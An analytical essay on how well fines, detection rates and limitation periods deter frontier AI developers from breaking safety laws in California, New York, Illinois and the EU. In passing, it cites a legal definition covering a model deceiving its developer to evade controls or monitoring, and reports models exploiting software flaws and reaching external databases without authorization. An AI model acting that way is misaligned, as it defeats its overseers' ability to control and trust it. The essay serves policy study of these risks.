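# Deterring violations of AI safety rules when detection is rare and delayed

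## What are the AI safety rules, and why are violations hard to see?

Frontier AI safety laws require companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage severe risks, follow what they published, and report serious incidents to the authorities. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such rules. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the European rules have been enforceable since August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

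Laws of this kind depend on deterrence, meaning that companies obey because they expect to be punished if they don't. A sanction is an action an authority takes against a violator, such as a fine, a court order to change course, or an order to withdraw a product. Detection probability is the chance that someone discovers a violation and a sanction follows, so a breach that investigators find but cannot prove does not count as detected. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the detection probability, reduced for any delay. A company with a one-in-ten chance of paying a $1 million fine faces an expected penalty of $100,000, or somewhat less if it would pay years later.

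Voluntary self-disclosure means that a company reports its own violation before the authorities learn of it, in return for lenient treatment. It differs from the incident reports that the AI laws require, which a developer may have to file even if it has broken no rule. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not consider filing such a report an admission of wrongdoing.

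### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became the model for the other two states. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models in-house. The framework addresses catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than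 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property because a model helped with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carried out a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control.

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced the text with wording close to California's through New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The replacement cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to the law firm alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by Morrison Foerster. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

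The EU AI Act is a much broader statute, and its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, describes this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, for example through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, secure them, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (*Article 55*).

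A voluntary Code of Practice details the Act's requirements, and providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories have two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The fines come from the Act itself, as the European Commission's *Article 101* shows.

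| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice above 10²⁵ operations |
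| What they must publish | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of framework and model report where needed to reduce risk |
| What they must follow | Their own framework | Their own framework | Their own framework, with a yearly outside audit | Duties to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and maintain cybersecurity |
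| What they must report | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Same, plus registration every two years | Same, plus yearly registration | Serious incidents; under the Code, a model report before release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
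| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who may act | Attorney general only, by civil suit | Attorney general, by civil suit; no private suits | Attorney general only, by civil suit; no private suits | European Commission, which fines directly; the EU Court of Justice can review the fine |
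| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026, and a year later for models already on the market |
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | European Commission |

The state laws' civil penalties for these breaches apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but none of the three statutes fines it for failing to do so. The statutes also don't specify how to count violations. If a developer skips the same promised test on six models, a California court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or six, with a maximum of $6 million. New York and Illinois do set a daily penalty for one offense, $1,000 for each day a developer fails to register.

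For providers with more than €500 million in turnover, the European cap on fines is a percentage of turnover, so a provider with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives misleading answers to its questions or refuses it access to a model. The state laws don't require providers to give officials access to their models.

A large developer's obligations under the state laws depend heavily on its own framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this design by arguing that prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology, while mandated transparency holds developers to their commitments. The drawback is that a company that promises little has few commitments to breach. A framework that commits the developer to test "where appropriate" is nearly impossible to violate, and a regulator who suspects a violation will have trouble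 specifying it.

### What an outsider can notice

Anyone with a web browser can notice a missing document. They can check whether the developer's site has a safety framework, whether a new model came with a transparency report, and whether a justification appeared within the 30 days allowed after a change to the framework.

To notice that a document is missing, an outsider has to know that the developer had a duty to publish it. That depends on training compute, which the transparency report need not include. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. New York and Illinois will help by publishing lists of the large developers that register, though these will omit any that don't. Published documents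 may also have gaps, because developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the original information for five years.

A false or incomplete public statement is hard to recognize without inside knowledge. Suppose a transparency report says that the company ran every assessment its framework calls for and found no dangerous capability. Outside researchers can test the released model and may catch a false claim about its behavior, but they cannot reconstruct which tests the staff ran before release, how hard the testers tried, or what the model did before the company added safeguards. The state laws also excuse a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A case will therefore often depend on what people inside the company knew at the time, and the evidence of that is in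 their messages and meeting notes.

The Illinois audit should make some of these statements checkable from 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may hold a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit covers the part of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in a different part.

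A skipped test, an unreported incident or a breach of the framework during internal use may leave no trace outside the company. Under all three state laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's own staff triggers no transparency report, however capable it is and however much of the company's work it does. The developer still sends a state agency a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarize, and an official who receives nothing cannot tell from that alone whether the company had nothing to report or never assessed the risk.

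Incidents raise a similar problem. The state laws define a critical safety incident in four ways. Three involve death, injury or actual catastrophic harm, which outsiders would probably hear about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That can happen entirely on the company's servers. The company would have to report it, but its own employees decide whether the added risk was material.

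The definition also excludes theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, unless someone dies or gets hurt as a result. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, reports that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. On a plain reading, such an intrusion would be reportable in California only if it caused one of the listed harms or involved the model deceiving its developer. The owner of the system that was broken into may at least notice the intrusion.

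California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company some reason not to investigate an odd log entry too closely. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This wording makes it harder for a company to argue later that nobody had reached a conclusion, but it doesn't help if nobody collected the facts.

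### Why discovery can take years

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test a new model for biological-weapons risks before staff use it widely. The team is behind schedule and skips the test, and no harm follows. No customer has a complaint, no competitor has lost a contract, and the only records are a gap in a testing log and a few messages. If the breach ever comes out, it will probably be because an employee discloses it (California and Illinois protect safety staff who do) or because the messages surface in a lawsuit about something else.

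The company holds nearly all the evidence in such a case, and that evidence is easily lost. According to act legal, the Commission reasons that early signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time the provider becomes aware of it. The European Code asks signatories to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years. The retention rule in SB 53 is much narrower. It covers the information that a developer redacts from published documents, but not test logs or internal messages. A developer that deletes those logs and messages on an ordinary schedule may have none left by the time anyone asks for them.

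Harm is an unreliable sign of AI safety violations, though it exposes many other kinds of corporate wrongdoing. The safety rules guard against rare and very large events, so most violations will cause no damage, and the rest may cause it long afterwards, perhaps through a later model that inherited the flaw. A regulator who waits for harm would miss almost every violation and learn of the worst ones too late for the sanction to prevent anything.

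Confidentiality also makes violations harder for the public to see. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. The public gets anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. One decent reason for the exemptions is that a detailed account of how a model got around its controls could help an attacker. But a journalist or researcher who learns of an incident cannot check whether the developer reported it.

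That leaves the officials, few of whom can judge the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues note that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York's statute places the responsible office inside the Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay its costs. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, and reports that a new university center with $55 million in backing will help it review frameworks. It is still unclear how many qualified people the office will hire.

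The Commission has the strongest powers of any of these authorities. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It alone is responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #11*). But a study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. The duties applied from 2025, but for the first year the Commission could neither investigate nor fine (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). For models already on the market when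 the duties began, this period without enforcement lasts two years (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

### Two older regimes for comparison

The AI laws are too new to have a track record, but two older bodies of US law that deal with hidden violations by companies do have one.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 prohibits companies and individuals with certain ties to the United States from bribing foreign officials to win or keep business. It also requires companies with securities registered in the US to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls, so recording a bribe as a consulting fee can be a second violation.

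US export controls prohibit companies from sending listed goods, software and technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules for commercial and dual-use items, including advanced AI chips. The rules still apply after the goods leave the US, so a reseller in a third country can also break them.

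Both are fair comparisons because the conduct is hidden in much the same way. The briber and the official both want secrecy, and a shipment sent through a front company looks like an ordinary sale on paper. The company can also gain a lot, such as a contract or market it would otherwise lose, as a developer might by releasing a model months before a competitor. Discovery tends to come late, from records the company itself holds, often after the managers responsible have moved on.

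The main weakness in comparing AI safety violations with bribery and illegal exports is that the AI violations can leave less evidence outside the company. A bribe needs a recipient and a payment, and an illegal export needs a buyer and a physical or electronic transfer, so somebody outside always knows something, but a company can skip a safety test without involving anyone else. Detection rates from bribery and export cases are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how often an internal breach of an AI framework would come to light, at least where officials look equally hard. Bribery and willful export violations are also crimes for which individuals can go to prison, whereas the state AI laws provide only civil penalties against companies. On the other hand, US authorities have to watch many thousands of exporters and multinational firms, but only a small number of companies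 train frontier models, so a well-staffed office could get to know each of them.

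## How large must a penalty be when few violations are caught, and those late?

Economists who study deterrence compare what a violator gains with what they can expect to lose. Gary Becker gave this comparison its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). He argued that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, lawbreakers differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and need no special motive.

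A risk-neutral company that cares only about money treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $10. If it gains G from a violation and pays a penalty S with probability p, it profits on average when G exceeds p × S, so the penalty must be at least G/p to deter it.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a risk assessment before each major release. The developer skips one assessment and gains $50 million by releasing the model earlier. If the authorities were certain to find out and collect immediately, a penalty of $50 million would cancel the gain. If they catch only one such violation in ten, the penalty has to be $500 million. At that rate, a court that only took back the $50 million would leave the developer $45 million ahead on average.

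Becker noticed that raising the detection probability takes investigators, lawyers and courts, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. If offenders are neutral about risk, a government could therefore save money by letting the detection probability fall toward zero and raising the fine to keep the expected penalty the same. For example, a $500 million fine with a 10% chance of detection and a $50 billion fine with a 0.1% chance both have an expected value of $50 million. Few companies could pay $50 billion, which is one of several reasons this advice fails in practice.

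Repeated violations are more likely to be detected. If each skipped assessment has a 10% chance of detection, a developer that skips seven has a 52% chance of being caught at least once. George Stigler, who built on Becker's work, added that an enforcement agency learns an offender's habits each time it catches him. He concluded in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that the offender therefore does best by making very infrequent attempts at very large sums. A developer would similarly run less risk by skipping a single assessment before its most valuable launch than by skipping them routinely.

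### Should the penalty follow the gain or the harm?

A penalty of G/p removes the expected profit from a violation. Economists often recommend a penalty of H/p instead, where H is the harm. The violator then pays, on average, for the harm it causes, so it breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose.

The two rules can give opposite results. If skipping the assessment causes expected harm of $20 million, the harm-based penalty at a 10% detection probability is $200 million. The developer expects to pay $20 million and gain $50 million, so it skips the assessment. Under the theory, this is the right outcome because the gain exceeds the harm. If the expected harm is $1 billion, the penalty is $10 billion and the developer does the assessment.

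Legislators who make a safety commitment binding probably don't want companies to break it whenever they would gain enough from doing so. Becker's own model implies full deterrence if every offense does more harm than good and enforcement is free. Stigler doubted that society places any value on the gains from crimes such as murder or arson. Polinsky and Shavell noted in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) that if those gains don't count, the state should aim for greater and possibly complete deterrence.

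The AI laws penalize a company only for breaking a rule. Polinsky and Shavell showed that under such laws, a penalty above the harm has no bad effects as long as courts make no mistakes, because a company that complies never pays it. G/p is then a minimum, and a legislature can safely set a higher penalty.

Mistakes in measuring the gain are a good reason to set the penalty higher than the estimated gain requires. If a regulator puts the developer's gain at $40 million instead of $50 million and sets a $400 million penalty so that the expected penalty is $40 million, the violation still yields $10 million on average, even if the harm runs into the billions. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) calculated the effect of such errors for a million people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. With errors of at most $1 in measuring either,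 social welfare fell by 32% when liability followed the gain and by less than 1% when it followed the harm. Even when errors in measuring harm reached $25, welfare fell by only 4% under the harm-based rule.

That result is hard to apply to AI safety, where estimates of harm can be wrong by far more than a quarter of the range. Most skipped assessments do no damage, so the relevant figure is the expected harm, which is the size of a possible disaster multiplied by how much the violation raises its probability. Two competent experts could disagree about that increase by a factor of a hundred. Launch dates and sales figures at least provide some evidence of the gain. A sensible regulator would probably estimate the gain, set the penalty well above G/p to allow for error, and use the expected harm to decide which violations deserve the largest penalties.

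### What delay does to a penalty

A penalty due in several years deters a company less than one due today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. The discount rate measures how much less the penalty counts for each year of delay. At 15% a year, a dollar due in four years is worth about 57 cents now. If the developer in the example has a 10% chance of paying and would pay four years after the violation, the penalty has to rise from $500 million to about $875 million to have the same effect.

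The 15% discount rate is an assumption. A fast-growing company that can earn more than that on new computing capacity would discount the penalty more heavily, and a manager who expects to leave within two years may barely consider it.

The example so far has a single chance of detection, but a hidden violation usually stays discoverable for years. Let h be the detection rate per year, r the discount rate and T the limitation period, all in continuous time. The chance that the violation is still hidden after t years is e^(−ht), and the chance that someone discovers it in the next short interval dt is h × e^(−ht) × dt. A dollar of penalty paid at that moment is worth e^(−rt) today. Adding up these amounts from the violation to the end of the limitation period gives the present value of each dollar of penalty:

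h/(h + r) × (1 − e^(−(h + r)T))

The first factor depends on how the rate of detection compares with the discount rate. If h is 10% and r is 15%, it equals 0.4, so a penalty with no deadline for bringing a case counts for 40 cents on the dollar, even though someone eventually discovers the violation. The second factor accounts for the deadline. With a five-year limitation period, the whole expression is 0.285, and it takes a penalty of about $175 million to offset a $50 million gain. With a one-year period, the expression falls to 0.088 and the necessary penalty rises to about $565 million.

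The five-year figure is much lower than the $500 million in the first calculation because the developer now faces a 10% risk of discovery every year instead of once. Over five years, the chance of discovery is 39%.

| Detection rate per year | One-year limit | Five-year limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.7 billion | $742 million | $425 million |
| 10% | $565 million | $175 million | $125 million |
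| 30% | $207 million | $84 million | $75 million |

*Penalty needed to offset a $50 million gain, at a discount rate of 15%.*

Extending the limitation period from one year to five provides most of the gain in deterrence. Abolishing the limit altogether adds less, because potential violators already discount penalties that come so late, but it still matters when detection is very slow.

These figures rest on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the company pays on the day of discovery. If investigation and litigation take another two years, the five-year figure at a 10% detection rate rises from $175 million to about $236 million. The second is that the detection rate stays constant. In practice, it may fall as the company deletes old logs and the people who remember the violation leave.

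In the example, the developer gets its gain at the start and keeps it. Suppose instead that it saves $12.5 million a year by never running the assessments, until someone discovers the violation. Detection then ends the savings as well as triggering the penalty. If there is no limitation period, the expected gain is 12.5/(h + r) million dollars and the expected penalty is S × h/(h + r). The discount rate cancels out, so the penalty only has to reach 12.5/h million dollars, or $125 million at a detection rate of 10%. Doubling the detection rate halves this to $62.5 million. For a gain of $50 million at the start, the same doubling would only lower the required penalty from $125 million to $87.5 million.

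Davis (1988), in *Time and Punishment*, modeled an offender who chooses how often to offend, knowing that offending more often brings detection sooner and so puts future income at risk. He found that raising the probability of detection is more likely to deter than a comparable increase in penalties, whatever the offender's attitude to risk. This result applies better to an ongoing violation than to a one-time violation, such as a skipped assessment.

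### How long does California have to sue?

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the section of SB 53 that creates the penalty, sets no deadline for the attorney general to sue. When a statute sets no deadline, California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 340* by default allows one year for a suit on a statute for a penalty "to the people of this state". On the most natural reading, the attorney general therefore has one year to sue for an SB 53 penalty.

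California's consumer privacy law also set no deadline for civil suits by the attorney general, so the one-year default applied. In 2023, the attorney general's office sponsored a bill to extend the period to five years. *AB 1546* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, called one year "unreasonably short", since investigators may have to trace data flows with an expert, interview witnesses and go to court to enforce subpoenas. Business groups replied that the short period was deliberate, because the attorney general has an experienced privacy unit and needs less time than the new privacy agency, which had five years. An AI safety case would require much the same investigative steps, and the technical evidence would probably be harder to interpret.

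It is less clear when the year begins. Under the discovery rule, the limitation period starts only when the plaintiff discovers the violation or has reason to suspect it. The US Supreme Court refused in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) to apply this rule to federal suits for civil penalties, but California courts apply it more readily. In *People v. Experian Data Corp* (2024), the San Diego city attorney had sued a data company in 2018 for failing to tell consumers promptly about a data breach. Both sides agreed that the company first broke its duty in September 2013, which was outside the four-year period for unfair competition claims. The trial court dismissed the claim for penalties, but the California Court of Appeal reversed, holding that when a California statute does not address the question, courts presume that the discovery rule applies unless fairness weighs against it.

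California's attorney general would rely heavily on that ruling in an SB 53 case, and could add that the court cited an earlier decision applying the discovery rule to penalties for secret eavesdropping. A developer would have two decent answers. First, the Experian case concerned the four-year period, not the one-year default. Second, another decision had denied the discovery rule for a claim requiring no injury, and the Experian court distinguished it partly because the city attorney had alleged real harm to consumers. The developer could argue that this distinction doesn't apply to a skipped assessment, which may have injured nobody.

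Even if the discovery rule applies, the one-year limitations period starts when the plaintiff suspects wrongdoing, and the plaintiff must then investigate. The California Court of Appeal left open whose suspicion counts when several public offices are involved. A developer might argue that the year began when a state agency received an ambiguous incident report.

The necessary penalty depends heavily on whether the attorney general's year to file runs from the violation or from its discovery. In the example, with a detection rate of 10%, the penalty must be about $565 million if the year runs from the violation. It falls to $125 million if the year runs from discovery, provided that the attorney general always files in time and the company pays promptly. If the year runs from the violation and investigators need six months to prepare a case, only violations discovered in the first six months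 lead to a penalty, and the necessary penalty exceeds $1 billion.

The legislature could settle the matter by adding one sentence to SB 53. It has already written the discovery rule into the limitation periods for water and air pollution cases, as the Experian ruling pointed out. California's *Government Code section 12654*, which covers fraud against the state, allows suits within six years of the violation or three years of when officials knew or should have known of it, up to a maximum of ten years. Similar wording in SB 53 would require no new investigators and would lower the penalty needed for deterrence by hundreds of millions of dollars in the example.

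### How the caps compare with the developers' revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from the company's securities filing. At that rate it takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, about every eight minutes. The $50 million gain in the example equals about six and a half hours of revenue. Releasing a new model a week early would bring in roughly that much if it raised sales by 4% for that week, though part of the money would cover costs.

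A $1 million cap cannot deter a violation that gains the developer $50 million, even if the authorities are certain to catch it. With a 10% chance of immediate detection, the cap offsets a gain of at most $100,000. If the yearly detection rate is 10% and a one-year time limit runs from the violation, that falls to about $88,000. Deterrence would then require $565 million in penalties, so the attorney general would have to prove 565 separate violations and win the maximum for each. Courts will often award less, because SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can charge for repeat violations makes little difference.

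The attorney general might also present a breach as unfair competition, which has the four-year limitation period. But the maximum penalty appears to be only $2,500 per violation, so a large total would require a very large number of violations.

The EU's cap of 3% of worldwide turnover allows much larger fines. Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That covers every five-year figure in the table above. It would offset a $50 million gain if each dollar of penalty had an expected present value of at least 2.5 cents. If the gain were $500 million, perhaps from releasing a major model several weeks before a rival's, each dollar would have to be worth at least 25 cents. With a detection rate of 10% a year and a discount rate of 15%, the penalty would reach that value only if regulators had at least four years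 in which to bring the case.

The gain from a violation can be far out of proportion to a company's turnover. A research company funded by investors, with almost no sales, could train a dangerous model and face a maximum penalty of €15 million in Europe. In the three states, its revenue would be too low for it to face any penalty.

A developer also stands to lose customers, staff and investors if a violation becomes public, and no statute caps those losses. If they total L, the violation is profitable only if G exceeds p × (S + L). With a $1 million penalty and a 10% chance of immediate exposure, L would have to be $499 million to deter the example violation. A company worth $500 billion would lose that much if its value fell by about 0.1%.

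The limitation period also doesn't apply to reputational losses, since customers can react to a scandal from six years ago. If the yearly chance of public exposure is 10%, the loss needed to deter a violation falls to about $125 million. Investors might easily lower a company's value by that much, so reputation may already deter some violations that the statutes don't.

It would be a mistake, however, to count on the reputational loss L. It depends on the public learning of the violation, so an authority that settles quietly or keeps its findings confidential reduces L considerably. Customers who bought a model that works well may not care that its developer skipped a test, and they have few alternatives if the other developers look no better. Fear of a scandal also gives the company a reason to hide the evidence, which lowers the detection rate.

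### What limits very large penalties

Raising penalties that are too small has several limits, the first being that companies can only pay what they have. A firm is judgment-proof if a penalty exceeds its assets, and the excess has no effect on its behavior. Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Similarly, a developer with $100 million would treat a $500 million penalty as $100 million. At a detection probability of 10%, it would expect to lose $10 million and would skip the assessment.

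Limited assets are less of a problem under the AI laws than under strict liability. Shavell compared strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, with negligence, where it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Companies with few assets take too little care under strict liability. Under negligence, they start taking full care at a lower level of assets, because proper care removes their liability entirely instead of making it less likely. Similarly, a developer that follows its safety framework avoids the penalty for breaking it. For the penalty to deter a developer, the developer therefore needs enough assets to pay G/p, which may be several hundred million dollars, but doesn't need enough to pay for a catastrophe. The largest developers probably have enough to pay G/p.

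For smaller companies, Shavell went through several remedies, all of them imperfect:

- Compulsory liability insurance makes a company pay in advance for the risk it creates. It improves care if the insurer can check precautions and tie the premium to them. Otherwise it can make the company more careless, since the insurer now bears the loss. Shavell's example of something insurers struggle to check was how well a utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant, and the quality of an internal model evaluation is a similar case.
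- A minimum level of assets keeps out companies that couldn't pay. It also keeps out some that would willingly cover the expected harm, a drawback that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted for compulsory insurance as well.
- Extending liability to a parent company or a shareholder works if that party has money at stake and can control what the developer does.
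- Prison is a threat even to people with no assets, but it is expensive for society.

He also considered direct safety regulation, which makes a company take precautions before it starts a risky activity. Its value depends on whether the regulator knows which precautions to require.

Another objection, from Stigler, is that severe penalties for minor offenses remove marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages an offender from doing something worse. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, Stigler wrote, he might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if any breach carried a $1 billion penalty, a developer that had skipped an assessment would have no further reason to avoid lying about it in its transparency report or deleting the test logs. The remedy is to scale penalties to severity and keep the highest for concealment and the most dangerous conduct, which requires a high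 maximum. SB 53 tells courts to consider severity, but it caps penalties at $1 million, so the penalties for a minor lapse and a serious deception can differ by only a few minutes of revenue.

Courts also make mistakes, and large penalties make those mistakes expensive. Suppose the authorities sanction 10% of developers that skip an assessment and wrongly sanction 2% of those that carry it out. Skipping then adds only eight percentage points to the risk of a sanction, so the penalty has to rise from $500 million to $625 million to deter equally well. A developer that carried out the assessment would still face an expected loss of $12.5 million. Stigler thought that convicting innocent people weakens both deterrence and confidence in the system.

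Large penalties are likely to make companies too cautious. A company may delay a safe and useful model or spend months documenting tests that add nothing. It may also promise less in its framework, so unless the law sets minimum standards for what frameworks contain, higher penalties could make them vaguer without improving safety. Legislators can limit both effects by reserving the largest penalties for knowing violations, where courts are less likely to punish an honest mistake, and by specifying which assessments every framework must contain.

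Becker recognized that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, in which case the probability of punishment, p, falls as the penalty, S, rises. If doubling the penalty from $500 million to $1 billion halves the chance that a court imposes it, the expected penalty stays at $50 million. His historical example is eighteenth-century English law, which provided for the death penalty even for less serious crimes, although the courts seldom carried it out for those. Judges might accept a large fine more readily if it is based on something they can check, such as a multiple of the company's gain or a share of its turnover.

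Finally, some of the disasters that the safety rules address could leave nobody to collect a penalty. If skipping the assessment adds a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident that kills everyone, the expected toll is more than 80,000 lives. A company worth $500 billion that considers only its own value would count an expected loss of $5 million, a tenth of what it gains by skipping. No fine payable after the accident, however large, could make up the difference, because no court would exist to impose it.

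A penalty for the skipped assessment itself doesn't have this defect. In the other 99,999 cases the company, the court and the evidence all still exist, so the state can collect a penalty that reflects the expected harm even though no harm occurred. But the authorities must find a violation that has left no damage behind, so they also need measures that act before harm occurs.

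## Does a likelier or faster penalty deter better than a larger one?

In studies of real offenders, people respond more reliably to a higher risk of getting caught than to a harsher punishment. The evidence on companies is weaker, but it also gives little support to relying on larger fines alone. In the simple model, by contrast, doubling the penalty has the same effect on a risk-neutral company as doubling the detection probability, because each doubles the expected penalty.

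Part of the explanation is that exposure also damages a developer's reputation, and a larger fine adds little to that damage. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would bring a $1 million fine and $100 million in lost business. Its expected loss is $10.1 million. Doubling the fine raises that to $10.2 million, while doubling the chance of exposure raises it to $20.2 million.

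### What crime research has found

The US National Institute of Justice summarized a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). Its first point is that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment. In a later review, *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the claim to the certainty of apprehension. A person can lose friends, a job and social standing through arrest alone, whatever sentence follows.

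The evidence that severity matters little comes from cases where punishments rose sharply. In Florida, people move to the adult courts and face harsher penalties at 18, but researchers found no significant drop in offending at that age. In a national survey, young men estimated their risk of jail for car theft to be 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age of majority, but there was no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's three-strikes law did have an effect, as people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one strike.

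Research on policing has found stronger results. Nagin cites Denmark, where robberies rose sharply after the German occupiers arrested the entire police force in September 1944. During terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall rose by roughly half and crime fell. In a randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter mainly by being visibly present before a crime. He found little sign that responding faster or investigating better afterward increases the risk of arrest.

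There is much less evidence on speed. Nagin notes that researchers have studied it little, partly because it is hard to measure. Theory also doesn't settle whether faster punishment deters better when the punishment isn't a fine. An offender always gains by paying a fine later, but might sensibly prefer to get a prison term over with. Tyler (2025) reviewed research on perceived risk and ranks speed behind likelihood but ahead of severity. For company fines, the best argument for speed is still that companies give less weight to payments they will make later.

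### How far do these findings apply to companies?

The Danish case also suggests caution in applying this research to companies. Fraud rose less than robbery when the police disappeared, presumably because a patrol was never likely to see it. A skipped safety test is more like fraud than robbery, so an AI regulator needs some other way to convince companies that they could be caught, such as inspectors with access to internal records.

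The findings on severity come mostly from adding years to sentences that were already long. Nagin believes that the first increments of punishment deter considerably and later ones much less. In an experiment he cites, the near-certain threat of a short time in jail made people pay overdue court fines, and he concludes that certainty works only if the consequence is unpleasant enough. California caps its penalty at $1 million, which a large developer earns in minutes, so raising the cap would be an early increment. Nagin's research therefore gives California no reason to keep the cap at that level.

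Companies may also respond to the severity of a penalty more than street offenders do, because a release decision can take weeks and involve lawyers, whereas many street crimes are impulsive. Nagin's evidence on certainty almost exclusively concerns the chance of apprehension. It covers little of what happens between discovery and sanction, when a case against a well-funded company can easily fail.

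Direct evidence on companies is mixed. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 eligible studies of how laws, sanctions and regulators affect corporate offending. They grouped comparable results and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Those four involved either regulatory policy, which includes inspections and agency resources, or several measures together. None concerned punitive sanctions alone.

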